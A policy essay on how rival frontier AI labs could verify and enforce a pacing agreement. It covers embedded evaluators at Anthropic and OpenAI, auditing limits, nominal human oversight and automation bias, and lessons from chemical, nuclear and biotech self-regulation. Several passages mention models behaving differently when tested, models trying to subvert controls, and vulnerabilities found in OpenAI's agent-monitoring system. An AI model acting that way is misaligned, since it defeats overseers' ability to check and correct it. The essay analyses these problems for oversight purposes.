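Anyone can check whether a company has published a report it promised, but it is harder to check whether the report is right. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey too small and too loosely worded to reveal much about risk. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the true figure exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found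 it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which readers of the public version could not have worked out.

Anyone, including a rival, can buy access to a released model and test its safeguards. Thousands of users try to get around them, so a serious gap probably won't stay secret for long. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists several things that tests of a finished model miss. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

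The pace of training is harder to observe because rivals see only occasional releases. Suppose a developer's models normally gain an average of 10 points per release on a capability index, with a standard deviation of 4, and the developer promises to hold the average gain to 8. A rival that wants to keep false accusations to about 2 percent would wait to accuse the developer until its average gain is two standard errors above 8. If the developer cheats and still gains 10 points on average, it has an even chance of escaping suspicion after about 16 releases, or four years at one release a quarter. The race may end before then.

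Even insiders have trouble measuring the pace of AI development. METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks in the late summer and autumn of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If Anthropic had promised to slow down by a fifth and done so, the 1.9 would have fallen to about 1.5, which is still inside the interval. A waiting period is much easier to check than a limit on pace.

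A company's internal use of AI is the least visible of all. A rival can't see whether a person approved an experiment, and the company may not know everything its own agents do. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI was using in July to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR has not verified this. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

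### Audits, whistleblowers and computing records

An outside auditor compares a company's records with a standard. This works well for checking a waiting period or a list of who can access a model, but less well for human approval, since the log entry is the same whether the officer studied the file or just clicked "approve". Stigler similarly thought that inspecting cartel members' accounts gave only limited assurance, and that there was no substitute for getting the prices from the buyers. The equivalent for someone auditing an AI company would be to interview the people who approve decisions and watch them work.

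Auditors also need a claim they can test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who contributed to METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, and outside scientists could spot an evaluator who was too friendly to the company. The need for testable claims is a reasonable objection to the Accord's timetable, under which companies hire auditors before settling their standards.

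Whistleblowers can reveal breaches that don't appear in any record. Stigler's formula applies to them too, with *n* as the number of people who know about the breach. If each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, a breach that 100 people know about has a 63 percent chance of coming out that year, and one that five people know about has a 5 percent chance. A secret training run is therefore more likely to be exposed than one team's decision to stop reviewing its agents' work, because more people know about it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic risks or violations of the act. An employee who reported only that the company had broken an agreement with its rivals might not be protected.

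Large training runs leave physical traces because they need many chips and a lot of electricity. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips store occasional snapshots of a model's weights, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of its training. Such a system might catch a forbidden training run, but it would be less useful for detecting faster research. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so an inspector who tracked only the amount of computing would have missed it.

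It would help to know what the company used its computers for. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A pacing agreement would probably have to guarantee access to that breakdown.

### What embedded evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators can follow a company's decisions as it makes them. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects them to observe models during training, speak directly to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report.

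Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, a biosecurity group. Six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's conclusions but can require redactions.

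According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share METR's main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. When a committee of the British parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on December 4 to provide the unredacted report. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

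Anthropic's reason for secrecy was that the information could speed up other developers. Under a pacing agreement, a rival would have the same reason to withhold detailed evidence about how it makes progress. An evaluator could avoid much of this conflict between secrecy and verification by checking only whether the company had kept to a waiting period.

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.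 Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says they do not meet Sam Altman's September commitment to employee-level access.

Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said in December that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which might leave the group unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Even if an evaluator cannot say whether a company complied, it can tell rivals that the company prevented it from finding out, and an agreement could treat such a refusal as a breach.

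### The comparison with bank supervisors

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects Amodei's comparison of METR to bank supervisors because METR has too few people, has close social ties to AI company staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot send them away. The criticism is correct about authority, but it is weaker as an objection to METR as a source of information, since METR published findings that Anthropic's public report had left out.

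Legal authority doesn't guarantee good supervision, either. Examiners who stay with one bank for years may come to see things as its managers do. *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, raised concerns that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation does not require case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate. Politics can also weaken supervisors. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's leading Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism.

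Supervisors may also find a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Embedded evaluators with no power to order changes would depend even more on what rivals, customers and governments did with their findings.

### Who pays and appoints the checker

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, although it accepted free use of the company's models. But a company can reward an evaluator in other ways. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives even an unpaid evaluator a reason to soften its criticism.

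Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build evaluation capacity. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it has more to lose than METR from a quarrel with a leading developer. Anthropic sensibly says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, but it still chooses its evaluators.

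An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who chooses and pays auditors greatly affects what they report. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned some of 473 factories to a new system. This system assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent a second team to repeat some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59 percent did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

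Developers could pay into a similar pool and let a government body or another independent party choose the evaluators. Random assignment would be difficult at first, because few groups have the necessary skills, and METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Repeat checks by a second evaluator would be easier to introduce. But alignment is harder to measure than pollution, so two honest AI evaluators might disagree more often than two honest pollution auditors.

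### When the reviewer stops deciding

Nominal oversight breaks an agreement on human authority even when an officer still signs off on decisions and the log is complete. Oversight can become nominal without a conspiracy. A manager can raise the number of cases per shift until careful review becomes impossible, or reviewers may stop reading because the AI is usually right.

In March 2023 ProPublica described how the US health insurer Cigna used software to review claims. The system, called PxDx, compared each claim with a list of tests and procedures Cigna accepted for each diagnosis. It flagged mismatches, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to submit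 50 denials and that the doctors did not open patients' files.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost services, uses simple sorting rather than AI, and applies only after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. Patients can also appeal. These points matter to how much harm the system did, but they don't explain how a doctor could judge a claim in 1.2 seconds. The case also shows that human oversight can become nominal even when the system is only a list of codes rather than advanced AI.

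People also defer to automated advice when they have time to check it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the problems it failed to flag, although the gauges showed them clearly. Students without the aid missed 3 percent of the same problems.

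Professional training helps only partly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 main cases.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
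| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

The experienced radiologists would look no better than the beginners if an auditor checked only the cases where the AI was right. Real systems also make errors much less often than this one, so reviewers have less reason to be suspicious. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) found that people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7 percent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did.

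The share of errors that a reviewer catches may therefore fall as AI improves. If the lender's officer catches 40 percent of errors instead of 60, then at a 1 percent error rate a $30 review is worth its cost only if the average error costs the lender at least $7,500, up from $5,000. The firm then has another reason to drop the review, and while the review lasts, it protects the people affected less.

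Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that most require oversight that people generally cannot provide. Green argues that such policies make matters worse by making faulty algorithms appear legitimate and letting agencies and vendors shift blame to the person who signed off. Green proposes that an agency first have to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. A similar rule for companies would require a firm to test its reviewers before counting their approval as human authority.

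Green's conclusion may be too pessimistic for some jobs. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused a computer tool to show child welfare workers some incorrect risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The workers had other information about each family and real discretion to use it, whereas Cigna's doctors, if ProPublica's account is right, looked only at the system's result.

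### Signs of real authority

The most obvious measure is the override rate, the share of AI decisions that the reviewer changes, but it doesn't show by itself whether the reviewer is checking those decisions. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, a careful reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors will override nothing in about 92 percent of batches of 100 decisions, and a reviewer who never reads a file will produce the same record in those batches.

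A rate above zero is also ambiguous. The three reviewers below each override 8 decisions in 1,000.

| Reviewer | AI errors per 1,000 decisions | Real errors caught | Expected catch from 50 planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully, good AI | 10 | 8 | 40 |
| Overrides at random, good AI | 10 | Almost certainly none | Fewer than 1 |
| Reads carelessly, poor AI | 100 | 8 | 4 |

An evaluator can test whether human review is more than nominal by planting cases with known mistakes in a reviewer's normal work and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports already do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. With 50 planted cases, a catch rate of 80 percent is accurate to within about 11 percentage points. Reviewing 50 extra applications at $30 each would cost the lender $1,500 per officer, and doing so every quarter would take about 5 percent of an officer's time. Reviewers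 would also see mistakes more often, which may keep them more alert. However, the planted mistakes have to resemble the AI's real ones, and a firm that designs its own test will be tempted to make it easy.

The time an officer spends on each decision is easy to record. An officer who handles 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has an average of 72 seconds for each, which may be enough for a simple application but not for a long one. A very short time is strong evidence that nobody is judging the case, but a long time is only weak evidence that somebody is, because an officer can leave a file open without reading it. Recorded times are therefore more useful for flagging possible breaches than as a target for officers to meet.

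The power to stop a system needs its own test. An evaluator could ask the authorized person, without notice, to halt the AI, then measure how long it takes and whether staff can carry on with essential work. The evaluator should also find out what happened to the last employee who stopped or overruled the system. If a shutdown would close the business for a week, or make the employee lose a promotion, nobody will use the power to order one.

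Rivals could tell each other what share of planted errors their reviewers caught, or how long a shutdown took, without revealing how their AI works or giving away many commercial secrets. An outside evaluator could measure both in the same way at every firm. Human approval would then be easier to check than the pace of training, even though it is much less visible at first.

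## Penalties, and what other industries' self-policing shows

Catching a firm that breaks an agreement achieves little if nobody is willing to punish it. Some penalties, unlike retaliation by rivals, leave the agreement in place, but each has a downside for those who impose it.

### Who pays for a penalty

A developer with a bad reputation can lose customers and recruits. But a customer who leaves over a broken promise gives up the model it preferred, and an applicant who turns the company down may give up a very large salary. Neither can expect to change the company's conduct by acting alone. Some of the people harmed, such as loan applicants rejected by an AI system, are not the developer's customers and have nothing to withhold. The public may also blame a whole industry for what one firm did. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) notes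 that the industry as a whole often bears the costs of failed self-regulation, so the firm responsible bears only part of them.

An industry association that expels a member loses the firm's fees and its influence over the firm, which can then do openly what it had been doing in secret. Expulsion is also a limited penalty. Jennifer Nash, writing on the environmental codes of US trade associations, points out that firms can enjoy many of an association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without joining. The remaining members may also fear an antitrust suit from the expelled firm.

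Members could instead keep the offender in the association and withhold a shared benefit, such as the warnings about vulnerabilities and threats that Frontier Model Forum members give one another. But a developer without these warnings would be easier to hack, and the theft of its model weights would endanger everyone.

Insurers can charge a careless firm more or refuse to cover it, but an insurer that does either risks losing the premium to a less cautious competitor. It also has little reason to worry about a catastrophe so large that its policy would cover only a small part of the damage.

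Large buyers can require a safety practice in their contracts if they are willing to give up the best or cheapest model when its developer refuses. But buyers may also want less restraint than the agreement requires, as the US government did in its February dispute with Anthropic, when it punished the company for keeping its promise.

The threat of regulation works differently because a new law would affect every firm. Suppose each of six developers could gain 4 units by secretly breaking a rule, a breach raises the chance of a strict law by 20 percentage points, and the law would cost each developer 10. A developer that cheats gains 4 and loses an expected 2, so it still cheats. The other five also lose an expected 2 each, or 10 in total. Together they would benefit from spending up to 10 to prevent the breach, but none would spend more than 2 alone. The threat therefore gives firms a good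 reason to police one another if they can find a way to share the cost.

Legislators need time and political support to make the threat of a law believable, and the firms they want to regulate lobby against it. The law would also burden companies that had kept their word, so legislators may hesitate to pass it.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried to police itself with almost none of these penalties. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies started a program called Responsible Care the next year, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in October 1989. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) report that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. The industry's own polls showed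 that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a well-run company could do little on its own to protect its reputation.

Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes listed what companies had to do but not what they had to achieve. The pollution code, for instance, required continuing reductions in waste but did not specify an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress each year. One association board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the program, but it had never done so.

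King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which US factories report their emissions. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members tended to be large and owned about a third of the plants.

A pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. A plant's total emissions in a year were

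*E* = Σ *w*<sub>*c*</sub>*e*<sub>*c*</sub>

where *e*<sub>*c*</sub> is the number of pounds of chemical *c* that the plant released. The weight *w*<sub>*c*</sub> is 1 divided by the number of pounds at which the law requires a company to report an accidental spill. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for fairly harmless ones, so a pound of the former counts 5,000 times as much.

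Large plants and plants in dirty sectors emit more, so King and Lenox estimated how much a plant of a given size would emit in each sector and year. They scored each plant on how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size. This let them fairly compare, for example, a large maker of synthetic fibers with a small maker of industrial gases.

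Companies that joined were larger and better known than those that did not, and they polluted more than others in their own sectors. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, but that test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. None of the tests showed members improving faster.

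The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members began cutting emissions faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing attention to them. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their early emissions more fully, which would make members look dirtier at the start. The results are strong evidence that members were not the companies improving fastest, but weaker evidence that the program achieved nothing.

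King and Lenox think the program gave poor performers a "smoke screen". A company with high emissions could point to its membership, and outsiders had trouble telling it apart from a company that had made real changes. They also contrast the industry with fishing communities that agree to limit their catch. Fishers are trying to save the fish they live on, whereas the chemical companies were trying to save their reputation, which they could do partly through public relations.

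The industry responded to this criticism. One of its representatives told Duke University's student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security program with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Outside certification became compulsory for members in 2005. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that more successful programs often use outside checks and, citing a federal report, that his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise".

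Later research found no clear benefit from third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after certification began, using 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same kind of comparison across 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

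These results don't rule out a small benefit. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017, but it does not compare members with non-members. The most likely reason for the disappointing results is that an auditor can certify a management system without checking whether the plant pollutes less. The White House Accord, which also has no penalties, carries the same risk because its auditors will assess a developer's internal controls.

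### The nuclear operators' institute

US nuclear utilities built a much stronger system. In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to escape stricter rules from the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The standard account of what followed, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, draws on more than a hundred interviews. Rees found that before the accident many utilities had run reactors much as they ran coal plants, with little appreciation of the greater danger.

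The book's title refers to the utilities' dependence on one another, since another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them. They also shared financial liability, because the Price-Anderson Act requires reactor owners to jointly pay for damage that exceeds the insurance of the plant where an accident happens. Devanney's opinion post *Why is INPO far more effective* calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that it explains why the industry acted so quickly.

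INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant every two years. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) examines the system as a possible model for offshore drilling. It reports that a third of the inspectors are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection only. The team spends two weeks at the plant and examines its management as well as its equipment. Engineers who inspect a competitor's plant also bring ideas back to their own.

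INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives of all the utilities in a private room and shows them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 has to explain why on the spot. At dinner, in front of a larger audience, INPO congratulates only the plants that received a 1. StoneTurn (2011), a consulting firm that reviewed safety regulation in the nuclear industry, calls this "management by embarrassment".

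Poor grades also cost utilities money, because the mutual insurer they own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges highly rated plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably risk losing its coverage. No utility has ever tried this. An ordinary insurer might keep such a customer for the premium, but the owners of a mutual would have to pay for the customer's accidents themselves.

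INPO's most famous case shows how these penalties depend on the regulator. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and increasingly critical letters, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not do enough. The NRC then ordered the plant shut. When the company proposed a plan for reopening, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) confirms that INPO had no legal authority over any utility. INPO could influence Philadelphia Electric because the NRC could keep the plant closed.

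Even so, more than three years passed between the first warnings and the executives' departure. INPO's authority also took time to develop. According to slides from a 2011 presentation at the think tank CSIS, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then gave it more power.

According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's chief executive told the oil spill commission in 2010 that a typical reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, while workers' exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six. Reactors produced 91 percent of their maximum output, up from 63 percent in the 1980s. INPO was not responsible for all of this improvement, because the NRC and the plants' owners were also working on safety. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members in the chemical industry,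 but researchers can't do that for INPO because every utility joined.

Safety and profit also aligned unusually well. A reactor that rarely shuts down sells more electricity. King and Lenox also note that government regulation limited competition between utilities. A utility that spent more on safety therefore had little reason to fear losing customers to a cheaper rival. An AI developer that lets people review its agents' experiments has no such protection from competitors.

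The system has failed at least once. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. StoneTurn reports that the NRC had placed the plant in its top category shortly before, and INPO's inspections had not prevented the damage either.

INPO keeps its grades from the public so that plant employees will speak freely to inspectors, and it fought the consumer advocate Ralph Nader in court for nine years to preserve this secrecy. In 1985 a review by industry leaders recommended naming the best and worst plants, and this was the only recommendation the industry rejected. StoneTurn thinks publication would make INPO more powerful. INPO's record suggests that public disclosure is not essential if rivals, insurers and a regulator can all see the results. This is encouraging for AI developers who want to protect commercial secrets,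 although they do not currently show their evaluators' full findings to any of these groups.

### Asilomar

Biologists restrained themselves with even fewer formal mechanisms in the 1970s. They had just learned to combine DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some feared accidentally creating new diseases. In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it.

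In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed to let the research resume under strict guidelines. Berg (1995) recalls that they had little data and that some prominent participants objected to the outcome. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned many of the guidelines into rules in June 1976, then relaxed them as the feared dangers did not appear (Xconomy, *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*, 2015).

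The moratorium carried no penalty. It probably held because it was short, covered a few named experiments and involved a small field. The later rules carried a strong penalty because NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold its money. According to the case study *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), many participants also seemed eager to avoid legislation. On the last night of the conference, a law professor frightened them by explaining what they might owe if their experiments hurt anyone, and they produced their recommendations the next day.

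Weak commercial rivalry is another possible explanation. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) notes that companies sent representatives to the conference, but nobody was yet selling a product made with the technique. The astronomer Martin Rees told Grace that scientists would find a similar consensus harder to reach today, partly because of commercial pressure.

The race to produce human insulin in bacteria somewhat supports this view. The competitors were groups at Harvard and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and a new company, Genentech. In 1977 the UCSF group announced that it had put the rat insulin gene into bacteria. That October, the Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the group had at one point used bacteria not yet certified for such work. The researchers said they had destroyed the material once they realized their mistake, and the experiment created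 no hazard. Competition had encouraged the breach, but it had also made rivals suspicious of how the group had worked so fast under rules that were slowing a similar project at Harvard.

Grace found, however, that companies followed the NIH guidelines more rigorously than most academic laboratories did. The rules did not bind firms that took no NIH money, and many people had expected industry to ignore them. But companies had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. The rules were also getting looser, so compliance became cheaper just as the commercial stakes rose.

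Weak rivalry therefore probably made the agreement easier to reach, but it doesn't explain why the rules lasted after companies arrived. NIH's control of research money and the falling burden of compliance seem more important. Frontier AI has neither advantage. No single funder supports the developers, and each month of delay sets a developer back further as AI speeds up AI research.

Asilomar also failed to restrain participants who set out to deceive the others. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that Soviet biologists at the conference had agreed to make biological weapons for their government in return for more research money. They pretended to know little, and nobody seems to have noticed. An agreement among scientists gave them no way to detect a secret state program, and NIH could not have punished one.

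### Where frontier AI fits

| | Responsible Care, 1990s | INPO | Asilomar and the NIH rules | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Public emissions data, but members graded their own compliance | Peer inspections, with grades shown to all chief executives | Published results, but little view of daily laboratory work | Released models are easy to test; evaluators see internal work only by invitation |
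| Shared fate | Industry's reputation | Reputation, political survival and accident costs | Fear of legislation and lawsuits | A disaster would hurt everyone, but a breach may win a lasting lead |
| Sanction | Expulsion, never used | Embarrassment, higher premiums, report to the regulator | None at first, then loss of grants | None in the Accord |
| State backing | Pollution laws, but no regulator enforcing the codes | NRC could close a plant | NIH made the rules a condition of funding | Possible future laws |
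| Number of members | 130–160 companies | 26 utilities in 2011 | A small research field | Six signatories of the Accord |

Frontier AI most resembles INPO in its small number of firms, but is closer to Responsible Care in almost everything else. A small membership makes it easier to notice a breach and share the burden of punishing it, but the six signatories have not set up a body to detect or punish breaches, and they would have to pay for one. INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010, or roughly $950,000 for each reactor. By comparison, METR assessed Anthropic this autumn with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff.

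*Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, draws design principles from long-lived fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, and two of them help explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care. In these communities, the people who checked compliance were users of the resource or answered to them, and penalties began small and grew with repeated or serious violations. INPO's inspectors come from other plants whose future depends on the result, and its penalties rise from an awkward meeting to a shutdown. The chemical association had gentle persuasion and expulsion, with almost nothing in between. An agreement between AI developers could start with a private report to rivals' chief executives, move to a public notice and extra inspections, and end with a report to a regulator.

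The last step would require a regulator that developers fear, and the government has so far given them little cause to fear one. Basu reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", but that David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. If officials regard the Accord as the solution, a company that breaks it has little reason to expect a law in response.

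Some of INPO's methods may also be hard to transfer to AI. The oil spill commission warned that, compared with nuclear power, offshore drilling used more varied and faster-changing technology, and its companies worried more about revealing secrets to competitors. Both problems apply at least as strongly to AI. A process that took three years at Peach Bottom would be far too slow for developers who release several models a year.

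### Does self-policing prevent better laws?

Some critics think a stronger industry body would make matters worse by persuading legislators that no law is needed. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes this case against Amodei's plan. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere and that competition makes AI more dangerous, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. Karpf wants government to hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause, and says that letting the industry shape its own regulation is a mistake even if its leaders mean well.

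Karpf's most specific objection is to embedded evaluators. Like Gyges, Karpf notes that they lack the government backing that bank supervisors have. Karpf expects them to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Karpf thinks an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that salary will eventually apply for one of those jobs, while an evaluator on an equal salary would depend on Anthropic's investors for the money.

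INPO's funding partly answers the point about pay. All the utilities contribute, so INPO can match industry salaries without any single plant paying for its own inspection. But INPO relied on the NRC, which supports Karpf's main argument. Karpf is less fair in presenting Amodei as a believer in self-regulation, since Amodei wants the law to require both evaluators and pacing. Karpf replies that Amodei favors only rules that give Anthropic an advantage over its rivals. That may be true of evaluators, which Anthropic already has, but the compulsory waiting period Amodei proposes is several times longer than the one Anthropic chose for itself.

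Voluntary schemes have taken the place of law in other industries. The oil spill commission describes how US electric utilities opposed regulation of coal ash, a toxic waste from power stations, and offered a voluntary plan instead. The Environmental Protection Agency backed off. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The commission's chairman ended the program in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

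Defenders of self-regulation reply that voluntary practices are often written into later laws. Legislators rarely know enough to write detailed technical rules from scratch, and it is hard to argue that a practice is impossible when several companies already follow it. NIH turned the Asilomar principles into rules within 16 months. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, much as companies had promised in Seoul in 2024.

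That can take a long time, however. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, published a recommended safety program for offshore operations in 1993. The federal government did not add the program to its workplace safety rules until October 2010, six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 people. In the meantime, the institute had a record of opposing stricter safety regulation, and the commission concluded that an organization that lobbies for an industry should not also police it. INPO's chief executive told the commission that INPO may not advocate for nuclear power.

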